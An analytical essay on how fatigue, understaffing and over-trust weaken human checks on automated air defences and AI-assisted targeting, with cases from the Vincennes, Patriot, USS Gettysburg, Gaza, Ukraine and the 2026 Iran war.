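Supervising machines can be as hard when little happens as when the operator is busy. In the 1940s, British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and report the rare times it jumped twice as far as usual. They began to miss more of the jumps within about half an hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

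Fan-out and queue calculations assume that an idle operator is ready to respond. If a radar operator has one contact to judge every two hours and needs ten minutes for each, her utilisation is 8 per cent. By that measure she has plenty of spare capacity, but she may be slow to notice the next contact when it appears.

Psychologists disagree about why detection declines. Some think that dull work lets the mind drift, which fits the pilots whose thoughts wandered more when automation left them with little to do. Others think that watching closely for something rare is tiring in itself. This matters for staffing because an extra task might help a bored operator but would hurt one whose attention is already worn out. Short watches and regular breaks make sense on either account, but they require more people than an understaffed unit has.

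Operators can become passive watchers when they supervise too many machines, just as they can when too little happens. In the FleetScape study, the pilots with 15 drones began to wait for problems, and a lone operator on a quiet radar watch may do the same. Both can end up out of the loop.

Many posts are quiet for part of the day and overloaded for another part. Suppose a post with one reviewer on duty around the clock gets 60 proposals a day, each taking ten minutes to review. The reviewer is busy 42 per cent of the time, so a planner might reasonably assign a second job. If 20 of those proposals arrive together during an attack, the last one waits more than three hours, even if the reviewer drops the second job at once. Adding a second reviewer would halve that wait, but each would then be busy only 21 per cent of the time and have even more idle time in which to lose concentration.

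## What happened when strained crews ran automated air defences?

Air defence crews have supervised automated weapons for longer than anyone else, and they often wait for hours and then have only minutes to act. A missile skimming the sea can reach a ship too soon after radar detects it for people alone to respond. Armed forces therefore automated much of this work decades before anyone offered them AI for choosing targets on land. *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002) dates one American programme for coordinating ships' air defences to 1977. The Navy's Aegis system, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and the Army's Patriot missile batteries both entered service in the first half of the 1980s.

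Both systems work mostly by rules that people wrote. The software labels an object according to its speed, height, heading and replies to identification signals. A machine-learning system labels objects using patterns learned from training examples, and even its designers may be unable to explain a particular label. Lessons from air defence therefore apply to machine learning only by analogy. The analogy is closest for the crew's job, which is to decide quickly whether to believe a machine's label. It is weaker for errors, because engineers can usually trace a rule-based error to a bad rule or a lost message and warn crews about it.

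In March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake and that the cause was under investigation (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*). Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter jet fired the missiles. If so, the incident may reveal little about automated batteries. Three earlier cases have official findings.

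### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. While the ship was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats, the airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

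Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, compared the crew's statements with the ship's computer recordings. The recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Sailors in the combat information centre, where a warship's officers follow and direct the fighting, had reported an F-14 fighter and, shortly before the ship fired, said it was descending. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed.

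The mistake seems to have started when an operator briefly saw a military code. The code probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas because his equipment was still set to receive signals from there. Fogarty thought crew members then unconsciously distorted later readings to fit the attack they were expecting. He called this "scenario fulfillment".

The crew had little experience of combat, guns were firing, and the display made it hard to see whether an aircraft was climbing, which was the most important fact. The large screens showed an aircraft's position, but to tell whether it was climbing, an operator had to compare successive altitudes on a smaller readout. The design assumed that people in a battle would read and pass on accurate data correctly.

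Fogarty blamed stress and fixation on the task rather than lost sleep, and the Vincennes fired in mid-morning, well outside the hours when alertness is lowest. He judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. But Captain David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides nearby, later said the Vincennes had handled the encounter too aggressively. He had followed the same aircraft and decided it was not a threat. Carlson's ship was not in the gun battle, so his job was easier, but his judgement shows that a crew could reach the right answer in the same few minutes.

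### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members. An American F-16 then fired at a Patriot radar that had been tracking it, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In a 2005 summary of its review, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, credited Patriot with success against the ballistic missiles it had engaged but found several serious weaknesses. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and the problem had not been fixed. Batteries also had too little information about what else was in the sky. Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, and crews had learned to trust the software.

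Patriot was designed for a sky with many enemy missiles and few friendly aircraft. In the war, it engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for each missile.

That ratio affects how far a crew should trust an alarm. Suppose the software never misses a real missile but mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties it gives about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms are friendly aircraft. In a war with 400 missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties, the same software would give about one false alarm for every 4,000 real ones. A crew trained for the second war would be right to trust the alarms there, but would risk shooting down friendly aircraft if it did the same in the first. The numbers are invented, and the real situation was more complicated because not every sortie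 passed a Patriot and some passed several.

A British board of inquiry reported that Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily check with anyone else. The Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had completed their training, but it focused on recognising generic threats and did not teach them how to spot a false alarm.

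John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for many years, studied the crews' part in the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he criticised designers for automating one function after another without working out what would be left for people to do. He also criticised training that drilled crews in routines instead of developing their judgement, and personnel policies that moved people on before they became expert. In his view, a crew is not really in control if it has the authority to overrule the machine but lacks the expertise to know when it should.

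Hawley's argument would apply even to a rested crew. It also raises concerns about understaffed units that cancel training, because expertise takes years of practice.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like the Vincennes, was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and the ships around it. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, it fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18F fighters as they came in to land. The first crew survived by ejecting just before a missile hit their jet. The second crew tried to outrun the missile fired at them, which passed about 100 feet away. The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

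The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with much of the text blacked out. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises the causes as too little training together, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly to stop a mistake.

The group had just launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships in the region. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the group then spent several hours defending itself against missiles and drones. During the evening, the group's commanders reassigned more of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. According to Marine Corps Times, the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators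 that the change had surprised him and that he had called his superiors to raise concerns.

The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes a change of shift in the combat information centre just as the defending aircraft were returning. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead had a fault. Crew members on the Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. When the jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", they mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

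#### Identification equipment that had failed unnoticed

Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment is meant to keep crews from shooting down friendly aircraft. A ship sends out a coded query, and only friendly aircraft can send the right reply. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the ship makes this check automatically before every missile shot and blocks the shot if the target gives a valid reply.

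The check offers much less protection when replies don't get through. Suppose a working system gets a reply from 99 of every 100 friendly aircraft and never gets one from a missile. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, and a crew under attack has good reason to worry about it. If the equipment has failed completely, the crew gets no replies from anything, so silence can't help them tell aircraft from missiles. An operator who doesn't know about the failure will still treat silence as strong evidence of a missile.

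The sailors on watch that night did not know that the ship's IFF was faulty. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that it had failed intermittently during the deployment and that nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that it was working. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* reports that they also faulted people at several levels for relying too much on information from the ship's technology. This resembles complacency, but the crew had fewer ways to catch the error than people in most of the laboratory experiments, because several of its other sources of information had also failed or weakened.

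Some of the faults were in the software. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and that they had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on fixing deficiencies in Aegis. Eyer writes that three kinds of message, including IFF replies and the positions that friendly aircraft transmit, were getting stuck in one of the ship's programs, and that the Navy had delivered the program without telling the crew about its faults. He says that one operator got a valid reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage, and that another recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report also got stuck.

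Eyer's details are less certain than the official ones because he wrote in early 2025, months before the Navy released its findings, and relied on unnamed sources. If he is right, two people on the ship had correctly identified the aircraft, and either could have prevented the shot by telling the captain out loud.

#### What the plan assumed

The accounts in TWZ, The Aviationist and Marine Corps Times make it possible to set the plan beside the conditions that night.

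| Assumption | Actual condition |
|---|---|
| IFF works, or the watch knows that it doesn't | It had failed repeatedly, and the watch did not know it was down |
| Ships and aircraft share their positions over Link 16, a military data network | The link had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening |
| The cruiser is used to working with the group it defends | It had spent 7 of the previous 45 days with the group |
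| The whole group trains together before it deploys | A planned 10-day exercise at sea lasted 2 days, because of a shortage of refuelling ships |
| The air defence commander knows the flight plan | The cruiser took no part in planning the strikes, and its watch did not understand when aircraft would return |
| Someone else will stop a mistaken attack | The officer overseeing the battle for the group gave no order to stop for almost five minutes |

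Most of these assumptions failed before the night began. One strike group official told investigators that two days of joint training had been enough to work through a list but not to find out what didn't work and try something else. Eyer also says the cruiser's performance in pre-deployment training would once have counted as failing. He thinks the Navy certified the ship anyway because it had too few cruisers to send another.

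#### Enough information and enough time

The investigators nevertheless concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. This finding makes it harder to explain the error by the speed of the attack alone.

But the information was spread across several ships and aircraft, and no one had all of it. Eyer says someone on the carrier announced over the air defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act on it. The Gettysburg's watch could have used that announcement if they had known to doubt their own equipment. The carrier's staff had less excuse, because the jets were about to land on their own ship.

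The investigators also found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. According to the timeline in Marine Corps Times, the Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, so he would have had to intervene almost immediately. The five minutes without a cease-fire order put other aircraft at risk but did not cause the hit or the near miss.

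Responsibility for the decision to fire, which the investigators called "neither reasonable nor prudent", fell mainly on Hodges. They found that he had little grasp of what was happening and that his team could not help him regain it. They also acknowledged that some earlier decisions that put him in this position were beyond his control. The Navy replaced him in January 2025, though Eyer says this was not a dismissal. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the group from its poor equipment and limited proficiency.

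#### Was the watch tired?

The investigators thought that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the watch's ability to understand the situation. They also noted that crew fatigue may have played a role, according to a Business Insider article that Ubirata Online reposted. The published accounts of the investigation don't give the number of hours anyone had been awake.

Fatigue is a reasonable suspicion because, by the Marine Corps Times timeline, it was nearly 2:30 a.m. in the Red Sea and the group had been fighting for hours. But the Gettysburg had returned to the Red Sea only a few days earlier, so its crew had had little time to be worn down by combat there. The people coming on watch at the shift change may also have been better rested than those they replaced, though they knew least about which aircraft were still in the air. A poor handover could equally have caused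 the error.

### The carrier's other mishaps

The Navy was more definite about fatigue in two of the Truman's later mishaps. On the night of 12 February 2025, the carrier collided with a merchant ship near Port Said, Egypt. The carrier was travelling through crowded waters at 19 knots, much faster than planned. Investigators listed fatigue and a "just get it done" atmosphere among the contributing factors. Nobody was seriously hurt, but eight sailors were less than ten feet from the impact. The investigators also blamed the captain for leaving safe navigation to his subordinates, although his last-minute order to turn probably prevented worse damage.

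They compared the accident with the two destroyer collisions of 2017, after which the Navy introduced stricter rules on rest between shifts. John Cordle, a retired captain who worked on those rules, says they do not apply in the same way to carrier strike groups, according to WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025).

A senior official told reporters that 18,000 posts at sea were unfilled but that the Truman's group had been certified as ready. A certification issued before departure can go out of date. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the Navy makes sure a carrier is close to fully staffed when it deploys, but that crew numbers tend to fall the longer it stays at sea. The Truman was away for about eight months.

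On 6 May 2025, near the end of the deployment, part of the gear that stops landing aircraft failed, and another F/A-18F went into the sea after its crew ejected. Sailors had reassembled the gear incorrectly, and a washer was missing. One sailor responsible for checking the gear had probably not done the visual inspection that would have revealed the problem. The investigators wrote that "fatigue was contributory to the crew cutting corners on maintenance", and linked the fatigue to a switch from day to night shifts. They also blamed staff shortages, poor supervision and sailors' limited understanding of the equipment.

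This finding is about maintenance crews on the carrier. It does not show that sailors on the Gettysburg cut corners, since they were doing a different job on a different ship more than four months earlier. It is still relevant to whether tired people check less. Unlike the tired people in the laboratory, the carrier's crews skipped checks, but they were also short-handed, poorly trained and busy with combat operations.

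The Truman lost another jet on 28 April, when the aircraft rolled out of the hangar as the carrier turned to avoid a missile. The Navy blamed a brake failure and poor communication, and its summary does not mention fatigue. The shootdown was one of four serious mishaps in about five months, and the explanations for them vary too much to be summed up as crew exhaustion.

### How much did fatigue matter?

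In all three air defence cases, the evidence for fatigue is weaker than the evidence for failures of training, equipment and command.

Command and training rank first among the causes of the Vincennes shootdown. Rogers had pursued the speedboats, so his crew was in a battle when the airliner took off, and nobody in the combat information centre caught a false report that they could have corrected from the readout. This ranking follows Carlson more than Fogarty, who cleared the captain. Equipment ranks third, because the display was poor but the data were right. Combat stress affected all of this, probably more than any other condition the crew was in, but Fogarty's explanation does not depend on lack of sleep.

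Equipment ranks first among the causes of the Patriot failures. The Defense Science Board identified an IFF problem that the Army already knew about and software that was poorly suited to this war. Training is a close second, and Hawley might well rank it first, since an expert crew could have questioned the system's classification of the Tornado. But even experts would have had only a minute and little outside information. Command ranks third because it sent a battery into action without its communications and left a known fault in place. Fatigue was not among the board's main findings.

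The causes are hardest to rank in the Gettysburg case, but the argument for putting command first is somewhat stronger than the others. Senior officers had sent the ship into combat with unreliable equipment and little joint training, and other people in the group could have stopped the attack even with the IFF down. Equipment and training follow closely. There is a strong argument for putting equipment first, because a working IFF would probably have blocked the shot whatever the crew believed. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, but it also describes the IFF malfunction and the money spent on repairs. Fatigue comes last, because the Navy mentioned it as a possible contributor but published no figures to support this.

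Like the destroyer collisions, these cases can't show how often strained crews make such mistakes. More than 30 American surface warships took part in the fighting around the Red Sea, and by late 2024 the Houthis had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times. A mistake can also end as a near miss through luck rather than good judgement. In February 2024 a German warship fired at an American drone by mistake, and the missiles failed to reach it only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

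The ranking also depends on what investigators can measure. Ships' computers record an aircraft's altitude and the moment of firing, but not how much sleep the person at the console has had. Fatigue could have made other failures worse, for instance by making sailors less likely to question a missing IFF signal or repeat an unanswered warning. If the Gettysburg's watch had worn the sleep-recording rings that some Navy crews have used, investigators could at least have established who was short of sleep when the jets came in to land.

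## What do Gaza, Ukraine and Iran show about AI-assisted targeting under strain?

There are credible signs from Gaza, Ukraine and Iran that people checking targets had too little time, too few colleagues or too much pressure to produce. Most of what the public knows comes from journalists and the unnamed officers and officials who spoke to them. After the Gettysburg shootdown, investigators questioned the crew, checked the ship's records and published part of what they found, but no government has published a comparable investigation of AI-assisted targeting in these three wars. Nobody has published measurements of how tired the people checking targets were or how many extra mistakes they let through because of it.

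| | AI system | Human check | Reported strain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | Lavender (marks people) and the Gospel (marks buildings) | By one account, about 20 seconds per person | Pressure to produce more targets | Unnamed officers; the military disputes it |
| Ukraine | Avengers (finds targets in video) and final guidance on drones | An analyst validates the target, or a pilot picks it | Heavy losses and missing soldiers | Officials' statements, field research and an opinion article |
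| Iran, Minab strike | Maven | Several stages, but no civilian-harm review | Little time and a nearly empty review team | Unnamed officials on an unreleased inquiry |
| Iran, Chinese ship | A chatbot | A closer look just before the operation | Pressure on analysts to work fast | Unnamed sources in one news report |

### Gaza

The best-known claims about Gaza come from the Israeli magazine +972. According to its reports, the Gospel recommends buildings to attack, while Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, summarises the main allegation that early in the war, staff often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, even though it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. The magazine's April 2024 report relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, who said Lavender had at one point marked as many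 as 37,000 people. If a tenth of those were errors, the list had 3,700 wrong names, though nobody outside the military knows how many of those people it attacked.

One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. This check would catch cases where Lavender had marked a woman by mistake, but it provides almost no evidence of whether a man belongs to Hamas.

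The officers' accounts suggest that the 20-second checks resulted from army policy more than from overload. They said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and then let staff adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. The officer who gave the 20-second figure spoke of doing dozens of these checks a day, and even 60 would take only 20 minutes, though he may have had plenty of other work. If the officers' explanation is right, a well-rested officer following the same policy would have missed nearly all the same errors.

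Officers also said their superiors shouted at them for more targets. One said that in wartime the army did not want to use manpower and time to investigate junior militants, so it accepted the machine's margin of error. In an earlier +972 report, from November 2023, a former intelligence officer said that staff who produced targets had no time to investigate them in depth and felt that the army judged them by how many they produced. None of the laboratory experiments on tired operators included a quota like that.

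The wish to get around a shortage of people predates this war. In 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, published a book under his initials, *The Human-Machine Team*, in which he described people as a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. He thought that no number of staff could produce enough targets in a war, so by his reasoning even a fully staffed unit would have had the same problem. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, later said that the military had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system had produced 100 in a day.

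The officers said little about fatigue, but one talked about grief. He said everyone in the unit had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. This is rare first-hand testimony about combat stress in people who approve an AI system's targets. It also suggests that people may defer to the machine because they know they are angry and distrust their own judgement, a reason the sleep experiments could not have found. We can't tell from one officer's remark how common this was.

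The Israeli military disputes this account. It said it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true if the rules required a real check and officers did not carry it out. Review times from the system's logs would help resolve the dispute, but the military has not released any.

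The six officers are a serious source because they have direct experience, but they are not a representative sample, and the 20-second figure comes from only one of them. Later commentary often overstates how well established it is. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" verifying a target, but cites no separate measurement. Independent reporting by The New York Times, based on more than 100 soldiers and officials, found in December 2024 that Israel had weakened its safeguards for civilians and used flawed methods to find targets. These findings make hasty review more believable, but they don't show how long the reviews took or what state the reviewers were in.

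### Ukraine

Evidence of understaffing is much stronger in Ukraine. The Cipher Brief, a national security website, reported in an opinion article that frontline units were operating at 50 to 60 per cent of authorised strength, and some at 30 per cent. The article doesn't name a source for these percentages or separate drone units from infantry. However, when Mykhailo Fedorov took office as defence minister in January 2026, he disclosed that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that two million men were avoiding mobilisation.

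Russia also deliberately targets drone operators. Since 2024 its elite drone unit, Rubicon, has attacked Ukrainian crews, vehicles and antennas well behind the front, and one brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week. That week was presumably exceptional, but one like it is enough for a brigade to lose most of the people who know how its equipment fails. The survivors also know that a wounded soldier may wait one to three days for evacuation, when the usual aim is about an hour.

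Skilled drone pilots are hard to replace. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, reported from their fieldwork in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the operator's skill. A unit that replaces experienced pilots with new ones will therefore probably need more flights for each hit, when it has fewer people to fly them.

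#### Moving the pilot away

One response is to get operators out of danger. Fedorov has said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". He first wants them to be able to fly drones from anywhere in the country, and ultimately wants full autonomy. On the ground, Ukrainian officials say that armed robots held frontline positions for 45 days in late 2025, while people controlled them from safe locations and reloaded them every 48 hours.

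A remote pilot is less likely to die and may sleep better, but there are no published figures on whether Ukraine's remote pilots sleep better. Commanders could also use remote operation to assign each pilot more machines.

The other response is to automate the last part of the attack, as on the drone in the European Defence Agency's example, so that the software can finish it without the pilot once she has marked a vehicle. Jamming is probably the main reason Ukraine wants this, since it would make sense for a fully staffed army too. But the automation also lets fewer crews do the same work. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in 2025 that such guidance raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, a crew would need between one and two flights per hit instead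 of six or seven. These figures are estimates from people in the field, not results of a controlled trial, and they don't measure whether the pilot marked the right vehicle.

Final guidance also moves the human check earlier. A pilot who steers all the way in can still turn away when a red cross on the roof becomes visible at 100 metres. Tired people are especially bad at changing their minds when the evidence changes, but with final guidance even a rested pilot can't turn the drone away once the link has failed. Her alertness matters in the seconds when she marks the target.

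#### Validating what the software finds

Ukraine also uses AI to find targets. Its Avengers software analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People validate the targets and decide which ones to use ammunition on. The Cipher Brief asks at what point this validation stops being real because exhausted analysts approve targets they cannot re-evaluate.

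The weekly total of 12,000 reviews doesn't show whether analysts are overloaded. At ten minutes each, the reviews take 2,000 hours, which 50 people could do in a 40-hour week, and an army of Ukraine's size can find 50 analysts. The reviews could still overwhelm a command post if many arrived there at once or half its staff were missing, but this depends on how the work is spread among posts, which Ukraine has not made public. The article reports no case of a Ukrainian analyst approving a wrong target because of exhaustion. It concludes that Ukraine provides "empirical evidence" that human oversight is receding. Its evidence for losses and growing automation is reasonable, but the claim that tired analysts are approving targets without proper review is an inference.

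Incentives may matter as much as staff numbers. Hehir criticises military interfaces that set high quotas for hits and reward battalions with weapons. Under one such scheme, in Ukraine, drone units earn points for strikes confirmed on video and exchange them for equipment. A short-handed unit has an obvious reason to want more equipment, and so to attack when it is unsure. However, someone reviews the video afterwards, which is a check that many targeting systems lack. The review comes too late to prevent a mistaken strike, but commanders could use it to identify crews that are making mistakes.

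### The pace of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System, this time with Anthropic's language model Claude running inside it. According to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), the combination helped to generate and prioritise targets. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons. Maven, however, is a decision support system, and people still had to approve its targets.

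American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Hehir reports that the United States and Israel together claimed to have hit 4,000 in the first four days, more than in the first six months of the air campaign against the Islamic State group. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

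Planners had drawn up the first day's target list beforehand, and may have reviewed a given target for years or for minutes. That day's total therefore doesn't show that proper checking was impossible, though critics often infer this from such totals. But a large number of strikes does make a low error rate less comforting, because a list that is 99.9 per cent correct still has one wrong target in every 1,000.

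### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account so far is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In interviews for it, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described small failures that accumulated.

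The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, but by about 2017 walls and entrances had separated it from the base. It operated openly, and a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. Someone could have stopped the attack at several points.

| Chance to catch the error | What happened |
|---|---|
| An intelligence analyst | Noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, and logged them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database |
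| The main database | Still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility |
| Satellite images | Officials reportedly used images about seven years old that did not show the school |
| Maven | Recommended the site for the first day; some staff expected the software to flag stale information |
| Civilian-harm specialists | None of them reviewed the site |

One person caught at least part of the error seven years before the strike, but the correction never reached the people choosing targets. After that, nobody is known to have caught it until the missiles had landed. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

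*Minab School Strike*, in The Free Press Journal, cites The New York Times as reporting that the images were about seven years old. That is odd, because the walls and the pitch were already there by around 2019. The images may have been older than reported, too coarse, or of the wrong part of the compound. Which explanation is right matters because a careful reviewer could have seen the school in a good image from 2019 but not in one from 2015.

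#### Did AI play a part?

The false target came from a wrong label already in the database, not from the AI. People have made the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because military databases still gave its old address.

But the officials did blame the way people used Maven. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied on it to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. If both accounts are right, the staff expected too much of the software, relying on it for a check that Palantir thought was their job.

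Maven's speed may also have contributed. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but before the attack much of that work took several minutes. They could have used the time saved to check the results, but the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for finalising targets. A slower system might have forced planners to choose fewer targets or ask for more time, though it might equally have left them with the same outdated record and even less time to question it.

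Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. That suggests the missing check was technically possible, although nobody has said how many anomalies the functions caught or missed. It is still unclear what Claude, as opposed to the rest of Maven, contributed to the choice of this site.

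#### Missing people, and perhaps tired ones

Minab offers direct evidence of understaffing. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one in the Pentagon cuts. The officials attributed the missing review partly to those cuts and partly to a decision not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine. Even a full team of ten might have made no difference if nobody had consulted it. A review might also have missed the error, since the specialists might have started from the same wrong label, although mapping the civilians around a target could have revealed the school.

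There is no comparable evidence of fatigue. The failures the officials described were old intelligence, haste, missing specialists and too much trust in software. Planners who rushed to finish a list in the last days of February may well have worked long hours, but the strike came on the first day of the war, so months of combat had not worn them down. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but it is not public whether they asked about sleep or workload.

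The known signs of exhaustion in this war concern ships' crews. In a summary of a Senate hearing, Banner and Backbone's *The Iran War Isn't Over for the Sailors Fighting It* reports that the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln was deployed from November 2025 to October 2026, that there were eight suicide attempts during that time, and that the acting Navy Secretary conceded the war was a strain on the Navy. These sailors did not choose the target at Minab, and most of their deployment came after the strike there.

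#### The official findings

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* points out that this conclusion is not binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The failure to verify that the mission found could have occurred whether staff were alert or exhausted.

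The Pentagon's report has been nearly complete for months, officials say. In October 2026, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that advisers to Hegseth planned to hold it back until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would try to force its release. Even a full report may leave gaps about the software. Hehir writes that when the department was asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether it had used AI.

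### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, the American military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source told CNN, which broke the story in September, that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

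Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

That second step probably caused much of the harm. The officers saw a report in a format they were used to trusting, with nothing to show that the claim came from a chatbot, as they would have known if they had read the chatbot's answer directly. Even an officer who took great care before approving the interception could have relied entirely on one machine's mistake.

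Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four sources told CNN the military was moving to intercept the ship, and two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* reports that the operation was called off once officials discovered the error. These accounts all relay CNN's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command, which had supplied the manifest information, did not respond to CNN's questions.

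Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook case of automation bias. It may be, but nobody has reported what the analyst checked before accepting the answer. An analyst who compared the answer with the manifest and misread both would have made a different mistake from one who never looked at the manifest. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see the source.

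Defense One (2026) describes a similar pattern among ordinary users. In a Wharton study, people using language models spent less and less time examining the answers and relied even on ones they knew were wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". The decline came with use and did not require sleep loss, so it would presumably affect a rested analyst too.

Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI is increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts may be more inclined to trust it. This is informed opinion about analysts in general. It is not known how many hours this analyst had worked, how many reports were due that day or whether a colleague was supposed to review them. There was also no single rule for checking AI-generated information before using it in operations, so even an analyst with enough time might not have known what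 check to make.

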